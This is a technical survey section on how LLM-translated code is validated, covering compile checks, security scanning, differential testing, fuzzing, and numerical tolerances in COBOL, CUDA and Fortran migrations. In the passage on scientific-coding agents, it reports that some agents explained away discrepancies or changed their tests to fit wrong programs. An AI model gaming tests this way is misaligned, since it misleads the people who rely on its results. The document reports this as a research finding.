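*Beyond BLEU* measures how many translations compile but produce different results from the original program. The researchers used Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, to generate 1,024 random C programs, each of which calculates a checksum from its intermediate values. They compiled every program with and without optimisation. LLM Compiler, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, then translated the machine code back into LLVM code, an intermediate language that many compilers use. The researchers compiled and ran this code and compared its checksum with the original program's.

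| Result | Without optimisation | With optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 566 of 1,024 | 919 of 1,024 |
| Crashed or timed out | 26 | 12 |
| Finished with a wrong checksum | 202 | 264 |
| Finished with the right checksum | 338 | 643 |

(The published breakdown has the two counts of wrong checksums the other way round, but the columns add up only in this order.)

Of the programs that ran to the end, 37% gave a wrong checksum without optimisation and 29% with it. Every rate was better with optimisation, but there were more silent errors in total because more programs ran to the end.

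The compile rate can be very misleading. With optimisation, RetDec, a conventional lifting tool, produced 986 programs that compiled, more than LLM Compiler did. But 982 of them crashed or timed out, and the other four gave wrong checksums.

The researchers also tested whether similar text indicates a correct translation. They compiled the lifted code back to assembly, a readable form of machine code, and compared it with the original using BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words or symbols, and the related CodeBLEU. The scores' correlation with correctness (r) ranged from −0.127 to 0.354, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest value accounts for only about 13% of the variation in correctness (0.354²). Without optimisation, wrong programs averaged 0.84 on the simplest version of BLEU, slightly higher than the 0.81 average for correct ones.

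The x86 instruction `lea` calculates a memory address, whereas a load fetches the value stored at that address. A translation that confuses the two can match the original almost everywhere and still compute the wrong result.

Randomly generated programs don't look much like code that people write, and the model made only one attempt at each, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary translation. Text similarity is probably a weak measure of correctness there too, because a one-character change can alter a program's result in any language.

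### Security flaws in translated code

Static analysis tools can also search for known patterns of unsafe code, which ordinary tests tend to miss. *When Code Crosses Borders* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some Python translations joined a database query and the user's text into one string, where the original Java had kept them separate with a `PreparedStatement`. If such a program looks up customers by name, both versions find the right customer when the user types an ordinary name, but in the Python version an attacker can type text that changes the query.

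Chang and colleagues collected 720 pieces of security-related code in C, C++, Java and PHP, 480 with a known flaw fixed and 240 with the flaw still present. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 translated them into Python, Go or Rust, producing 6,000 translations. Security researchers judged the translations by reading them. Depending on the model, 28.6% to 45.0% of the translations of fixed code introduced a vulnerability.

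Translations from C and C++ into Rust did best, with an average of 18.2%. Rust's compiler enforces memory rules that prevent many of the flaws in this part of the collection, and translations that used only Rust's safe features introduced none. So a strict compiler can rule out a class of errors, as long as the translator doesn't switch off the checks.

The researchers also tested how well automatic tools find the flaws. They chose 60 of the Python translations at random, labelled them by hand, and compared four static analysis tools with an LLM judge. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really have a vulnerability, and recall is the share of vulnerable programs that the tool flags. F1 combines the two:

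F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first two columns of numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Programs flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 9 | 7 | 77.8% | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| Semgrep | 23 | 12 | 52.2% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| VulnHunter | 15 | 11 | 73.3% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Bandit | 32 | 16 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
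| LLM judge | 23 | 19 | 82.6% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

The percentages imply that 24 or 25 of the 60 programs were vulnerable. Flagging all 60 would then give a precision of about 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of at least 57%. None of the static tools had a meaningfully higher F1 than that. This is partly a weakness of F1, since seven of CodeQL's nine warnings were correct, which would be useful to a developer. But CodeQL also missed 17 vulnerable programs, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a program is safe.

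The LLM judge clearly did better overall, mainly because it raised four false alarms to Bandit's 16. It found only three more vulnerable programs than Bandit. The judge also had more information than the static tools, which checked the Python code with their standard rules. It was a system of several models that was given the source program, the type of flaw to look for and a worked example. Because so few programs were vulnerable, the judge's recall of 76% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

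### Early rejection and repair messages

Compiling code often takes only seconds and requires no test data or running copy of the source program. When every translation fails to compile, as happened with one model's full-program translations from CUDA in *Kaizen*, there is no reason to prepare tests. Teams can also add rules for a particular library to a linter (a tool that checks code against a list of rules) with little effort. For example, a linter for the numerical library JAX could reject code that tries to change an array in place, which JAX does not allow.

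Compiler messages are also precise enough to guide repairs. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave models access to a compiler while they wrote code from descriptions. Errors about undefined names fell by 86.8% and syntax errors by 75.5%. Errors with vaguer messages fell less, for instance by 43.6% when the model had written in the wrong language. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025), the first round of feedback raised the success of a C-to-Rust translator by up to 24%. That system also checked whether the Rust code behaved like the C code, so the gain can't be attributed to compiler messages alone.

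Most compile errors involve types and names rather than grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that stops a model from writing code that breaks the target language's type rules. The method reduced compile errors by 74.8% and 56.0% on two sets of programming tasks, while enforcing the grammar alone would have reduced them by at most 9.0% and 4.8%.

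*Generative Compilation* (2026) runs the Rust compiler while the model is still writing. An unfinished program would normally fail to compile, so the system fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. For a small core of Rust, the researchers prove that this check never rejects an unfinished program that the model could still complete into a well-typed one. For the full language, they give only informal arguments.

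A repair can compile and still be wrong. Suppose a C translation has lost the line `#define MAX 101`. The compiler reports that `MAX` is undeclared, and the model adds `#define MAX 100`. The error message gives the missing name but not its value. Similarly, the static scores that Hou and Yang gave their Devito programs could confirm that a derivative was a permitted call, but not that it was the right derivative.

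As models have improved, a successful compilation has become less informative about whether a translation is correct. In the 2023 study, about 20% of all translations were correct, compared with just over half of those that compiled. Of the direct translations by Dipto and colleagues, 67.7% were correct, and the share among those that compiled was only slightly higher, at 70.7%. The remaining 29.3% of the compiled translations crashed, ran out of time or gave a wrong output.

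## Experiments with differential testing and generated tests

In *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues at American Express (2026) compared a 33,429-line COBOL program with its Java translation on 849 generated tests. The two programs agreed on every test, but when the researchers planted 450 faults in the Java code, the same tests caught only 47.6% of them. Running a translation can expose errors that a compiler accepts, but only if a test uses an input that triggers the error and compares the output it affects.

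### How differential testing works

A differential test has these steps:

1. Build the source and target programs so that both can run.
2. Choose an input, including any files or database records that the program reads.
3. Run the source program and record what it produces, such as printed text, files and its exit code.
4. Run the target program on the same input.
5. Compare the two records and investigate any difference.

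The comparison can find only the errors that its inputs trigger. For example, it reveals the mismatch between Java's `/` and Python's `//` only if an input leads to a negative quotient.

Fuzzing means automatically generating inputs, usually in large numbers. Most programs reject random text at once, so a grammar-based fuzzer builds inputs that follow the expected format. It may also try extreme values, alter earlier inputs, or favour inputs that reach code no test has run yet. The fuzzer stops when it finds a difference or runs out of time. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* counts a Rust translation as successful if the fuzzer finds no difference before the time limit, but describes this as an indication of equivalence, not proof.

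A fuzzer can also reject correct code. *RustAssure* (2025) reports that only 10 of 31 Rust functions passed another tool's fuzzing stage, because the fuzzer crashed. Symbolic testing, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that follow each path through the code, found 25 of the 31 equivalent to the original C. At least 15 of the 21 rejections were therefore wrong.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation that should hold between two runs. For instance, reversing a list of numbers should not change their sum. For models that process code, it usually means rewriting a program without changing its meaning, for example by renaming variables or inserting code that never runs (*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, 2025). A good translator should handle every version correctly. These rewrites change the program that the model has to translate, whereas fuzzing changes only a program's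 inputs. They also make a memorised translation less useful.

### Validating projects function by function

Earlier work compared the original and translated versions of single functions within a project. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2024) describes Oxidizer, which translates Go projects into Rust. It splits a project into functions, type definitions and global variables, and translates each piece after the pieces it depends on. It then runs the Go project's unit tests, records every function's inputs and outputs, and checks that the Rust function gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Stand-ins (mocks) replace any functions that the tested function calls, so a failure points to the tested function itself.

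Oxidizer checks whether recorded Go values fit the new Rust types before it tests the translation's behaviour. For example, a list in Go can be missing (`nil`) as well as empty, but Rust's ordinary list type has no missing value. A translation that uses this type loses a distinction the program may rely on, and the mistake could affect every function that handles the list. The type check exposes the mistake before it affects those functions.

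On seven open-source projects of up to 6,600 lines, an average of 73% of functions passed. A parallel project by other researchers validated 25.8% of its functions, or 45.9% of those that the unit tests ran. These two percentages imply that the unit tests ran only about 56% of the functions, so the method provided no evidence about whether the rest were correct.

*Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's later system, which handles projects that use external libraries. The data types in these libraries often hide their contents, so a language model writes converters between the Go and Rust types, and the system tests whether a value is unchanged after conversion to the other language and back. On six projects, an average of 95.83% of the translations compiled and gave matching outputs.

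Both systems still depend on the project's unit tests for their inputs. Mocks also hide errors in how functions connect, much as saved Fortran data hid the missing surface temperature in the climate model that Ren and colleagues ported.

### Kaizen

*Kaizen*, from July 2026, combines differential testing, fuzzing and metamorphic rewrites. It tests translation from CUDA to OpenMP, a set of instructions that programmers add to C++ code to run parts of it in parallel. It covers 16 scientific applications from seven domains, including physics, computer vision, deep learning and neuron simulation. The three translators are small open models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

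The researchers first rewrote each CUDA program with 15 kinds of change, such as adding misleading comments, unused variables or loops that never run. Some of these changes can introduce bugs. For example, swapping the conditions in `i < n && a[i] > 0` can make a program read past the end of an array. So the researchers compiled every rewritten program and ran it on the developers' own inputs before giving it to a model.

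In the main experiment, each model translated only the kernel. The researchers inserted it into a human-written OpenMP program, so any new error had to come from the kernel. They fuzzed each translation that compiled, using five sessions of up to 30 minutes each, and counted it as correct only if its output matched the CUDA program's on every input tested.

The table gives results for the fine-tuned versions of CodeLlama and HPC_Coder. It omits two applications for which neither model produced code that compiled. StarCoderBase, the third model, produced no compilable code for 14 of the 16 applications.

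| Application | CodeLlama, compiled | CodeLlama, correct | HPC_Coder, compiled | HPC_Coder, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| dense-embedding | 98% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| glu | 90% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| background-subtract | 97% | 91% | 95% | 87% |
| aidw | 99% | 47% | 99% | 100% |
| attention | 12% | 48% | 65% | 19% |
| assert | 0% | – | 41% | 75% |
| lif | 100% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
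| flip | 99% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| winograd | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| nlll | 63% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| ising | 96% | 0% | 0% | – |
| ace | 0% | – | 99% | 0% |
| burger | 0% | – | 98% | 0% |

Some correctness rates exceed the compile rates because the compile rates are averages over five sets of rewritten programs, while the correctness rates come from one set. Subtracting the correctness rate from the compile rate therefore doesn't give the share of silent errors.

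Of the 24 combinations of model and application with a correctness result, 11 scored zero, nine scored at least 87% and only four fell in between. The rewritten versions of an application share the same algorithm, so a model that mistranslates one essential step will probably do so in all of them. The hundreds of translations per application are therefore far from independent, and the effective sample is closer to 16 programs than to the 1,583 variants the researchers tested.

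#### A neuron model that passed the developers' tests

The application lif simulates neurons that fire and then rest for a short time. In one translation, the model removed unused variables that the rewriting had added, but it also deleted the neighbouring line `ref_time -= dt`, which counts down the resting time. The program still compiled and ran.

The translation also matched the CUDA program on all three of the developers' inputs, the largest of which simulated 500,000 neurons for 50 time steps. Fuzzing then produced an input with only 1,280 neurons and one time step on which the first neuron had the wrong value. A second failing input had 409,600 neurons and 200 steps. The error appears only if the random starting values put neurons into a state that triggers it, so a larger test is not necessarily better at catching it.

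The researchers found five other types of silent error. In dense-embedding, one faulty translation looped over 128 threads although the data had 768 columns, so it never wrote the last 640. A test with 128 columns or fewer would have missed this. In winograd, a translation calculated the row and column numbers with the same formula, so it processed only the diagonal of a grid, which would be 16 of the 256 positions on a 16-by-16 grid. The remaining types were a dropped intermediate value, a false assumption about how many threads run, and data that threads failed to share. None of the developers' inputs exposed any of the six types.

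#### Whole programs

The researchers also asked the models to translate 47 complete applications, both before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Compiled, before | Correct, before | Compiled, after | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 2 of 47 | 1 of 47 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| StarCoderBase | 7 of 47 | 3 of 47 | 1 of 47 | 1 of 47 |
| HPC_Coder | 11 of 47 | 3 of 47 | 13 of 47 | 7 of 47 |

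The fine-tuned models had scored between 67% and 72% on kernels alone. Those scores come from an earlier evaluation that used the developers' fixed tests, so part of the gap may reflect weaker testing of the kernels. Fine-tuning on kernels also made two of the models worse at whole programs, probably because they had learned to produce little besides kernels.

### The Locksmith Loop

Fuzzing works best on programs that take a few numbers as input. A COBOL program may read several files, query a database and call other programs, and some of its code may run only after a particular sequence of replies. Running the program can also require a correctly configured mainframe, according to *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025).

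In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) replace the outside systems with mocks, so that both programs run on an ordinary computer and receive the same replies. Their method, the Locksmith Loop, alternates between two phases.

The first phase searches for inputs that reach new branches, the possible outcomes of each decision in the code. Six algorithms search separately. One covers every pair of values, because many COBOL conditions depend on two fields at once. Five fields with four possible values each have 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen tests contain every pair. Another algorithm learns which values tend to open new branches. It scores each value as

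average number of new branches + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices made so far, n is how often the algorithm has tried this value, and c is a constant that sets how much it explores. Values it has rarely tried get a bonus, so it keeps testing them.

All six algorithms stopped within two or three branches of each other, which suggests that the remaining branches were blocked for structural reasons. In the second phase, an AI agent proposes a way to unblock one. It might make a mocked database return a rare status code, or insert a call to a paragraph (a named block of COBOL code). The system makes the same change in the COBOL and the Java. It keeps the change only if it unblocks new branches and the two programs still agree on the paragraphs entered, the sequence of external operations and the final values of the variables. The search then restarts with the changed programs.

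| Program | Lines | Branches run | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBACT01C, public demonstration code | 430 | 60 of 62 | 96.8% |
| CBSTM03A, public demonstration code | 924 | 108 of 146 | 74.0% |
| Internal production-like program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 | 91.90% |

The Java matched the COBOL on every accepted test, including all 166 for the largest program. A rule-based tool wrote the Java, and the agent repaired that tool whenever the outputs differed, so these results don't show how often a language model translates code correctly.

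For the largest program, the search alone reached 110 of 142 paragraphs. The paired changes reached 25 more and account for 105 of the 166 tests. A forced call can run a paragraph in a state that never occurs in real use. Agreement in such a state is evidence that the paragraph itself is correct, but weaker evidence that the Java program would reach it at the right moment.

### Why full agreement is not proof

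The Locksmith Loop accepted a test only if the programs agreed. When they disagreed, the agent repaired the Java generator or the mocks until they matched, so 166 out of 166 is the score when the work stopped. The repairs are valuable, but the perfect score does not estimate how the Java would do on new inputs.

Even if 166 fresh tests were random samples of a company's real transactions and all of them passed, they would rule out only error rates above about 1.8% at 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by 166). A system that processes a million transactions a day could still get thousands of them wrong.

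Tests with high branch coverage can still miss errors, since a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Suppose a COBOL program charges a 5% fee and cuts the result off after two decimals, while the Java version rounds it. On an amount of 10.00, both charge 0.50. On 10.10, the exact fee is 0.505, so the COBOL program charges 0.50 and the Java version 0.51. Either test alone counts as full coverage of that line. Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison could miss differences in rounding and in values that a program overwrites before it finishes.

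#### Planted faults in the larger program

The follow-up study measured this weakness. Its 849 tests covered 78.1% of the branches in the 33,429-line program, and comparing the programs had already led to 61 repairs to the Java code. The researchers then planted 450 faults one at a time, 45 of each of ten kinds. The table counts only faults in code that the tests reached.

| Planted fault | Caught | Rate |
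|---|---|---|
| Deleted write to a file | 43 of 43 | 100% |
| Deleted call to a paragraph | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Reversed condition | 39 of 42 | 93% |
| Deleted assignment | 26 of 38 | 68% |
| Changed comparison operator | 22 of 43 | 51% |
| Shifted field in a shared record layout | 6 of 19 | 32% |
| Array position off by one | 11 of 37 | 30% |
| "And" swapped with "or" | 13 of 45 | 29% |
| Wrong sign in a packed decimal | 6 of 37 | 16% |
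| Changed rounding or precision | 0 of 35 | 0% |

The tests reliably caught faults that changed which steps the program carried out, but mostly missed those that changed only a number. Ferenczi and colleagues examined 32 of the missed faults and found that 26 would have shown up only on inputs that none of the relevant tests contained. The other six did not change the program's behaviour, so no test could have caught them, and the 47.6% figure therefore slightly understates how well the tests did.

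The team based the kinds of fault on errors it had repaired during the migration, so the faults are more realistic than arbitrary changes. But a translator is unlikely to produce equal numbers of each kind, as the experiment did, and a different mix would give a different total. The tests also included only runs that ended successfully, so they did not check error handling.

#### Eleven translators tested again

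The same weakness affects published success rates. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) tested the released translations of 11 systems on newly generated inputs and found faulty code from all 11. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check had never compared the original and the translation on an input that would expose the defect. For example, one C function calculates n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation calculates n². For n = 3, the results are 15 and 9. The formal check released with that system never reached the step that compares the two programs. Even if it had, the translation would have passed if the check used only 0 and 1, where the two formulas agree.

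Even a large number of random inputs can all miss the same kind of case. A translated compression program reportedly passed tests on a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters, but it fails on an empty file because it writes nothing, while the original C program writes a final block.

Hassnain also planted bugs to evaluate the new tests, which caught 20% to 91% of them, depending on the system. The count of 160 defects is therefore probably too low. Only one of the 34 C-to-Rust systems in the survey had its own check tested on translations known to be wrong.

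### Whether models write tests that find faults

A team without good tests could ask a model to write them. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied this for finite-element programs, which divide a structure into small pieces to calculate, for instance, how it bends under load. The models wrote new code and tests from a specification rather than translating existing code.

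Fifteen models each wrote tests for 17 tasks, five times per task, without running anything. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected every deliberately faulty one for that task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%, and Gemma 4 31B the lowest, at 34.7%. A low rate could mean that the tests missed faults or that they rejected correct code.

Models that wrote correct programs more often did not always write better tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests succeeded.

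Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 cases in which an agent tested its own code but still submitted a wrong program. In 73.1%, the tests left out relevant situations. For example, an agent tested a perfect cube but not a distorted mesh. In 28.5%, the tests and the program contained the same error, as when Kimi K3 misread a material parameter the same way in both. In 12.0%, the agent explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit the program. These percentages are approximate because language models assigned the labels, and the three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 cases.

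The best results came from using one agent to write the code and another to test it. The tester saw the specification and could run the program, but couldn't read its source code. With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, 79 of 85 programs (92.9%) were correct, compared with 75 (88.2%) when the roles were reversed. Working alone and without running any code, the two models got 82.4% and 87.1% of programs correct. The study did not test a single agent that could run its own tests, so some of the improvement may come from running the code rather than from separating the roles.

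In translation, the source program supplies the expected outputs, so a model only has to choose the inputs. This should prevent most errors that tests and code share, but poor coverage would remain a problem. Writing tests from the source program rather than the translation also helps. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models write tests for buggy code, the coverage of those tests is a poor predictor of whether they detect the bug.

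*SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of test inputs for repairing C translations of 319 small COBOL programs. GPT-4o-mini's translations passed an average of 66.3% of separate tests after repairs guided by inputs from symbolic execution, and 54.7% after repairs guided by inputs the model had written. The three other models showed the same pattern, although the model-written inputs covered slightly more branches. Many of the separate tests contained odd spacing or unprintable characters, which symbolic execution also tends to produce, so its advantage could be smaller on ordinary data.

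A model can also write a fuzzer instead of individual tests. In *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025), one agent translates the code and a second keeps refining a fuzzer to find inputs on which the original and the translation behave differently. This system was among the 11 whose released code Hassnain found to be faulty, so this method doesn't guarantee finding every error.

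### Faulty source programs and changing outputs

The source program can itself contain errors. For three of the applications in *Kaizen* (burger, nlll and lif), some fuzzed inputs made the developers' CUDA program fail while the translation passed. Because one mismatch is enough to fail a translation, errors in the CUDA code may have contributed to the zero scores for these applications, but the researchers also found errors in the translations of lif and nlll.

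Whether to copy a bug depends on the purpose of the migration. Other systems may rely on the wrong result, and new problems are harder to trace when a team changes the language and the behaviour at the same time. Ferenczi and colleagues therefore preserve the bugs and leave improvements for later. Proving the behaviour correct would require a separate specification.

A program whose output changes from run to run is a poor oracle even if it contains no bugs. The output may depend on the time, random numbers, the order in which threads finish or uninitialised memory. Running the source program several times on the same input shows which parts of the output vary, although rare variations may not appear in a few runs. Hassnain compiled the C programs with different compiler settings and discarded inputs for which the results changed.

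Discarding such inputs avoids false failures but leaves that behaviour untested. A team can often do better by controlling the cause, for example by giving both programs the same fixed clock and the same recorded list of random numbers. The same random seed may not be enough, because two languages can generate different numbers from it.

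## Numerical comparison with the original program

Two correct programs often give slightly different numbers, because computers round most calculations that involve fractions. A team comparing a translation with its source program must therefore decide how large a difference to accept. The limit should be small enough to catch silent errors but large enough to accept correct translations. Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026), in *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, argue that a general test suite is not enough for scientific code, which needs a check that enforces numerical agreement with the original physical model.

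### Where silent numerical errors come from

COBOL programs usually calculate money in decimal. IBM's compiler keeps up to 30 digits in intermediate results by default, according to IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision*. Java, C++ and Python normally use binary floating-point numbers for fractions. Binary can't represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimal can't represent one third, so a loop that adds 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. If a translated program adds ten payments of 0.10 this way and tests whether they total 1.00, the test fails and the program takes the wrong branch without an error message. Decimal types such as Java's `BigDecimal` avoid this.

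The precision of the numbers also affects the results. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits and a 64-bit one about 16. In 32 bits, 16,777,216 + 1 is still 16,777,216, so a counter that increases by 1 stops growing at this value. Fortran normally treats a constant written as `0.1` as a 32-bit number, even in a 64-bit calculation, which makes its value about 0.1000000015. Python stores `0.1` in 64 bits, so a translation that keeps the constant is more accurate but gives a different result.

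Fortran stores a table column by column, while C and NumPy normally store it row by row. For a table with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), Fortran stores 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. A program that reads these numbers row by row gets (1, 4, 2) and (5, 3, 6). The total, average and largest value stay the same, so comparing only these summary figures would miss the error. Fortran also counts positions from 1 by default, while C and Python count from 0.

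The order of additions can change the last digits of a sum. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 when added from left to right, but 0.6 when 0.2 and 0.3 are added first. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, which changes the order. An exact comparison would therefore reject a correct translation if its result differed from the original's only because of the order of additions.

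A program can also read memory before writing anything to it. The value is then whatever happened to be there, perhaps zero on one computer and a huge number on another. If the source program does this, a correct translation may fail the comparison.

Other numerical errors come from mistranslated formulas and constants, such as the wrong derivative in the Devito example or the wrong deduction in the payroll program. Some of these errors take a long time to show. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code was used to port FESOM2, an ocean and sea-ice model with about 74,000 lines of Fortran, first to C and then to C++ with Kokkos. In the C version, the agent set a stabilising constant to 10^-9 instead of 0.1. The effect was negligible at the short time step used for quick tests. At the longer production time step, the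 model became unstable in the central Arctic, but only after about 110 simulated days. A code comment that gave the wrong value delayed the discovery by several working sessions. The researchers then made the agent quote the file, line and actual value whenever it described what the Fortran code did with a constant.

A comparison can also fail to show that the port omits a calculation. In some cases the port reserved memory for a quantity but never calculated it, so it stayed at zero. The Fortran model had not filled in that quantity at that stage either, so the two versions agreed. A check that each value lies in a physically possible range can flag the zeros before a later stage uses them.

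### Truncation and rounding in COBOL

When a result has more decimal places than the field that stores it, COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer writes `ROUNDED`, according to IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS, V6.3 Language Reference*. A two-decimal field therefore stores 123.456 as 123.45. A translation that rounds, which is a natural choice for a model, stores 123.46. This is closer to the exact amount but differs from what the source program stores.

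The translation stores one cent more than the original program when the third decimal is 5 to 9, and the same amount otherwise. If the third decimals are evenly spread, half the records differ by a cent, which averages half a cent per record, or about 5,000 dollars over a million records. For positive amounts the translation is never lower, so the differences don't cancel out.

The two programs can also round differently. With `ROUNDED`, COBOL rounds 123.445 up to 123.45, while Python's `round` applied to a decimal number gives 123.44, because it rounds halves to the nearest even digit. One in ten three-decimal amounts ends in 5, and the two methods round half of those differently, so 5% of records differ. Over a million records, the differences add up to about 500 dollars. A test with 20 random amounts would miss the error 36% of the time (0.95^20).

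The correct result can depend on the COBOL compiler. IBM's compiler always rounds the result of a floating-point operation, with or without `ROUNDED`, so the same statement can store 123.45 or 123.46 depending on the types of its operands. Micro Focus compilers have a setting that controls whether such results are rounded or truncated. To generate the expected values, a team should therefore run the source program with the compiler and settings that it uses in production, because a different compiler, such as a free one on an ordinary computer, may produce wrong values.

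Results can also differ on unusual inputs. If a program raises a negative number to a fractional power and does not handle the error, IBM's COBOL issues a message and uses the number without its minus sign, so −4 to the power of 0.5 gives 2. Java's `Math.pow` returns "not a number" for the same calculation, and Python's `**` returns a complex number.

### Why a fixed tolerance can be too loose or too strict

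A tolerance of one cent per record would accept every record in the rounding example and miss the 5,000-dollar difference. An exact comparison is usually better for decimal arithmetic, since a correct translation can reproduce every digit.

Exact agreement is often unrealistic for scientific programs, and a fixed tolerance is hard to choose because their quantities differ so much in size. Rain falling at 1 millimetre per hour is about 2.8 × 10^-7 metres per second, so with a tolerance of 10^-6, a translation that produced no rain at all would pass. The same tolerance is too strict for an air pressure of 100,000 pascals stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. Neighbouring numbers of that size are about 0.008 apart, so even the smallest possible rounding difference would count as a failure.

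A relative tolerance, such as one part in a million, scales with the numbers being compared, but it can reject correct results near zero. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10^-17 if the program adds first and 2.8 × 10^-17 if it subtracts first. The exact answer is zero and both results are only rounding error, but the first is twice the second, so they fail the comparison.

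#### Different standards for the two steps of an ocean port

Koldunov and colleagues split the translation into two steps, which avoided the need for a single tolerance. For the step from Fortran to C, they compared long-term statistics, because differences between the languages and compilers prevented the results from matching digit for digit. Over five simulated years, the typical difference in average surface temperature between the two versions was 0.006 °C.

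For the step from C to Kokkos, the researchers required identical results, which was possible because both versions could use the same compiler and the same order of calculations on a CPU. The results matched bit for bit over a simulated year of 17,280 time steps. They also kept the C version of each kernel in the new program. An optional check runs both versions on the same data and reports any difference, so a single mistyped coefficient shows up immediately.

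Rounding changes on GPUs, so the researchers compared GPU results with the original program's over 20 steps and set a separate limit on the difference for each quantity. Real bugs caused differences about a thousand times larger than normal rounding did. This test is quick and sensitive, but 20 steps could not have revealed the instability that took 110 days to appear. The researchers also compared runs over one or more years.

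The movement of sea ice matched the Fortran model less closely. After a year, ice velocities in the GPU version had a correlation of only 0.919 with those in the Fortran model but 0.99978 with those in the C version, so most of the difference arose between Fortran and C. It could come from an undetected error or from tiny rounding differences that grew over the year. Comparing two Fortran runs that differ only in rounding would help determine which.

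### LAFT and the reference envelope

*Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (Linck, Dennis and colleagues, October 2026) presents LAFT (LLM-Assisted Fortran Translation), a system from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). LAFT accepts a translation based on a numerical comparison with the original program. It translates Fortran into JAX, a Python system for calculations on whole arrays, which it can compile for GPUs.

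The researchers tested LAFT on the Kessler scheme, a simple model of warm clouds that tracks water vapour, cloud water and rain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen2.5-32B, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each translated it. An ordinary program, the bridge, converts Fortran's array order by fixed rules before and after each call, which removes one source of silent errors from the models' work.

#### The four checks

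1. A linter checks the code against LAFT's rules without running it. It can find, for example, calls to ordinary NumPy, unwanted changes to the array order, or a list of arguments that does not match the Fortran routine.
2. A short run on made-up inputs shows whether the code loads, compiles and returns finite numbers. It can find crashes, code that JAX can't compile, and some divisions by zero.
3. A driver program runs the complete translation, from initialisation to output files, on the same input data as the Fortran program. It can find parts that work alone but not together.
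4. A numerical comparison measures how far each output is from the Fortran result. It also checks that the arrays have the same shape, that temperatures are plausible and that amounts of water are not negative.

A translation that turned cloud water into rain above the wrong threshold could pass the first three checks and produce plausible temperatures and amounts of rain. Only the comparison with Fortran would expose the error, and only if the input data included cloud water values between the correct and wrong thresholds.

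LAFT also tests the bridge separately, using fields with the same value everywhere. Reordering the values in such a field doesn't change it, so this test could miss values that end up in the wrong places. The fourth check uses varied data and is more likely to catch them.

#### How the envelope works

Linck and colleagues compiled the same Fortran program in 22 ways, using compilers from four companies or projects, different levels of optimisation and different rules for rounding. One build ran on a GPU. The 22 builds produced 15 different sets of outputs from identical inputs. None of these sets is the single right answer, so the researchers used the spread between them to judge how large a rounding difference is acceptable.

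For each output variable v, such as temperature, the reference envelope is

ε_v = the largest value of |x_v,i(a) − x_v,i(b)|

over all grid points i and all 231 pairs of builds a and b. The error of a translation is

E_v = the largest value of |x_v,i(JAX) − x_v,i(Fortran)|

over all grid points, where the Fortran values come from one reference build. LAFT accepts the translation if E_v ≤ ε_v for every variable and the other checks pass.

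In an invented example, three builds give 20.001, 20.003 and 20.006 at the point where they differ most, so the envelope is 0.005. With the first build as the reference, LAFT would accept a translation that gives 20.004 but reject one that gives 20.009.

The test case had 128 columns of air with 56 levels each. The table shows the worst result among the four translations for each variable:

| Output | Reference envelope (ε_v) | Worst translation (E_v) | E_v / ε_v |
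|---|---|---|---|
| Potential temperature (K) | 1.1 × 10^-13 | 5.7 × 10^-14 | 0.52 |
| Water vapour (kg/kg) | 7.1 × 10^-17 | 6.2 × 10^-17 | 0.87 |
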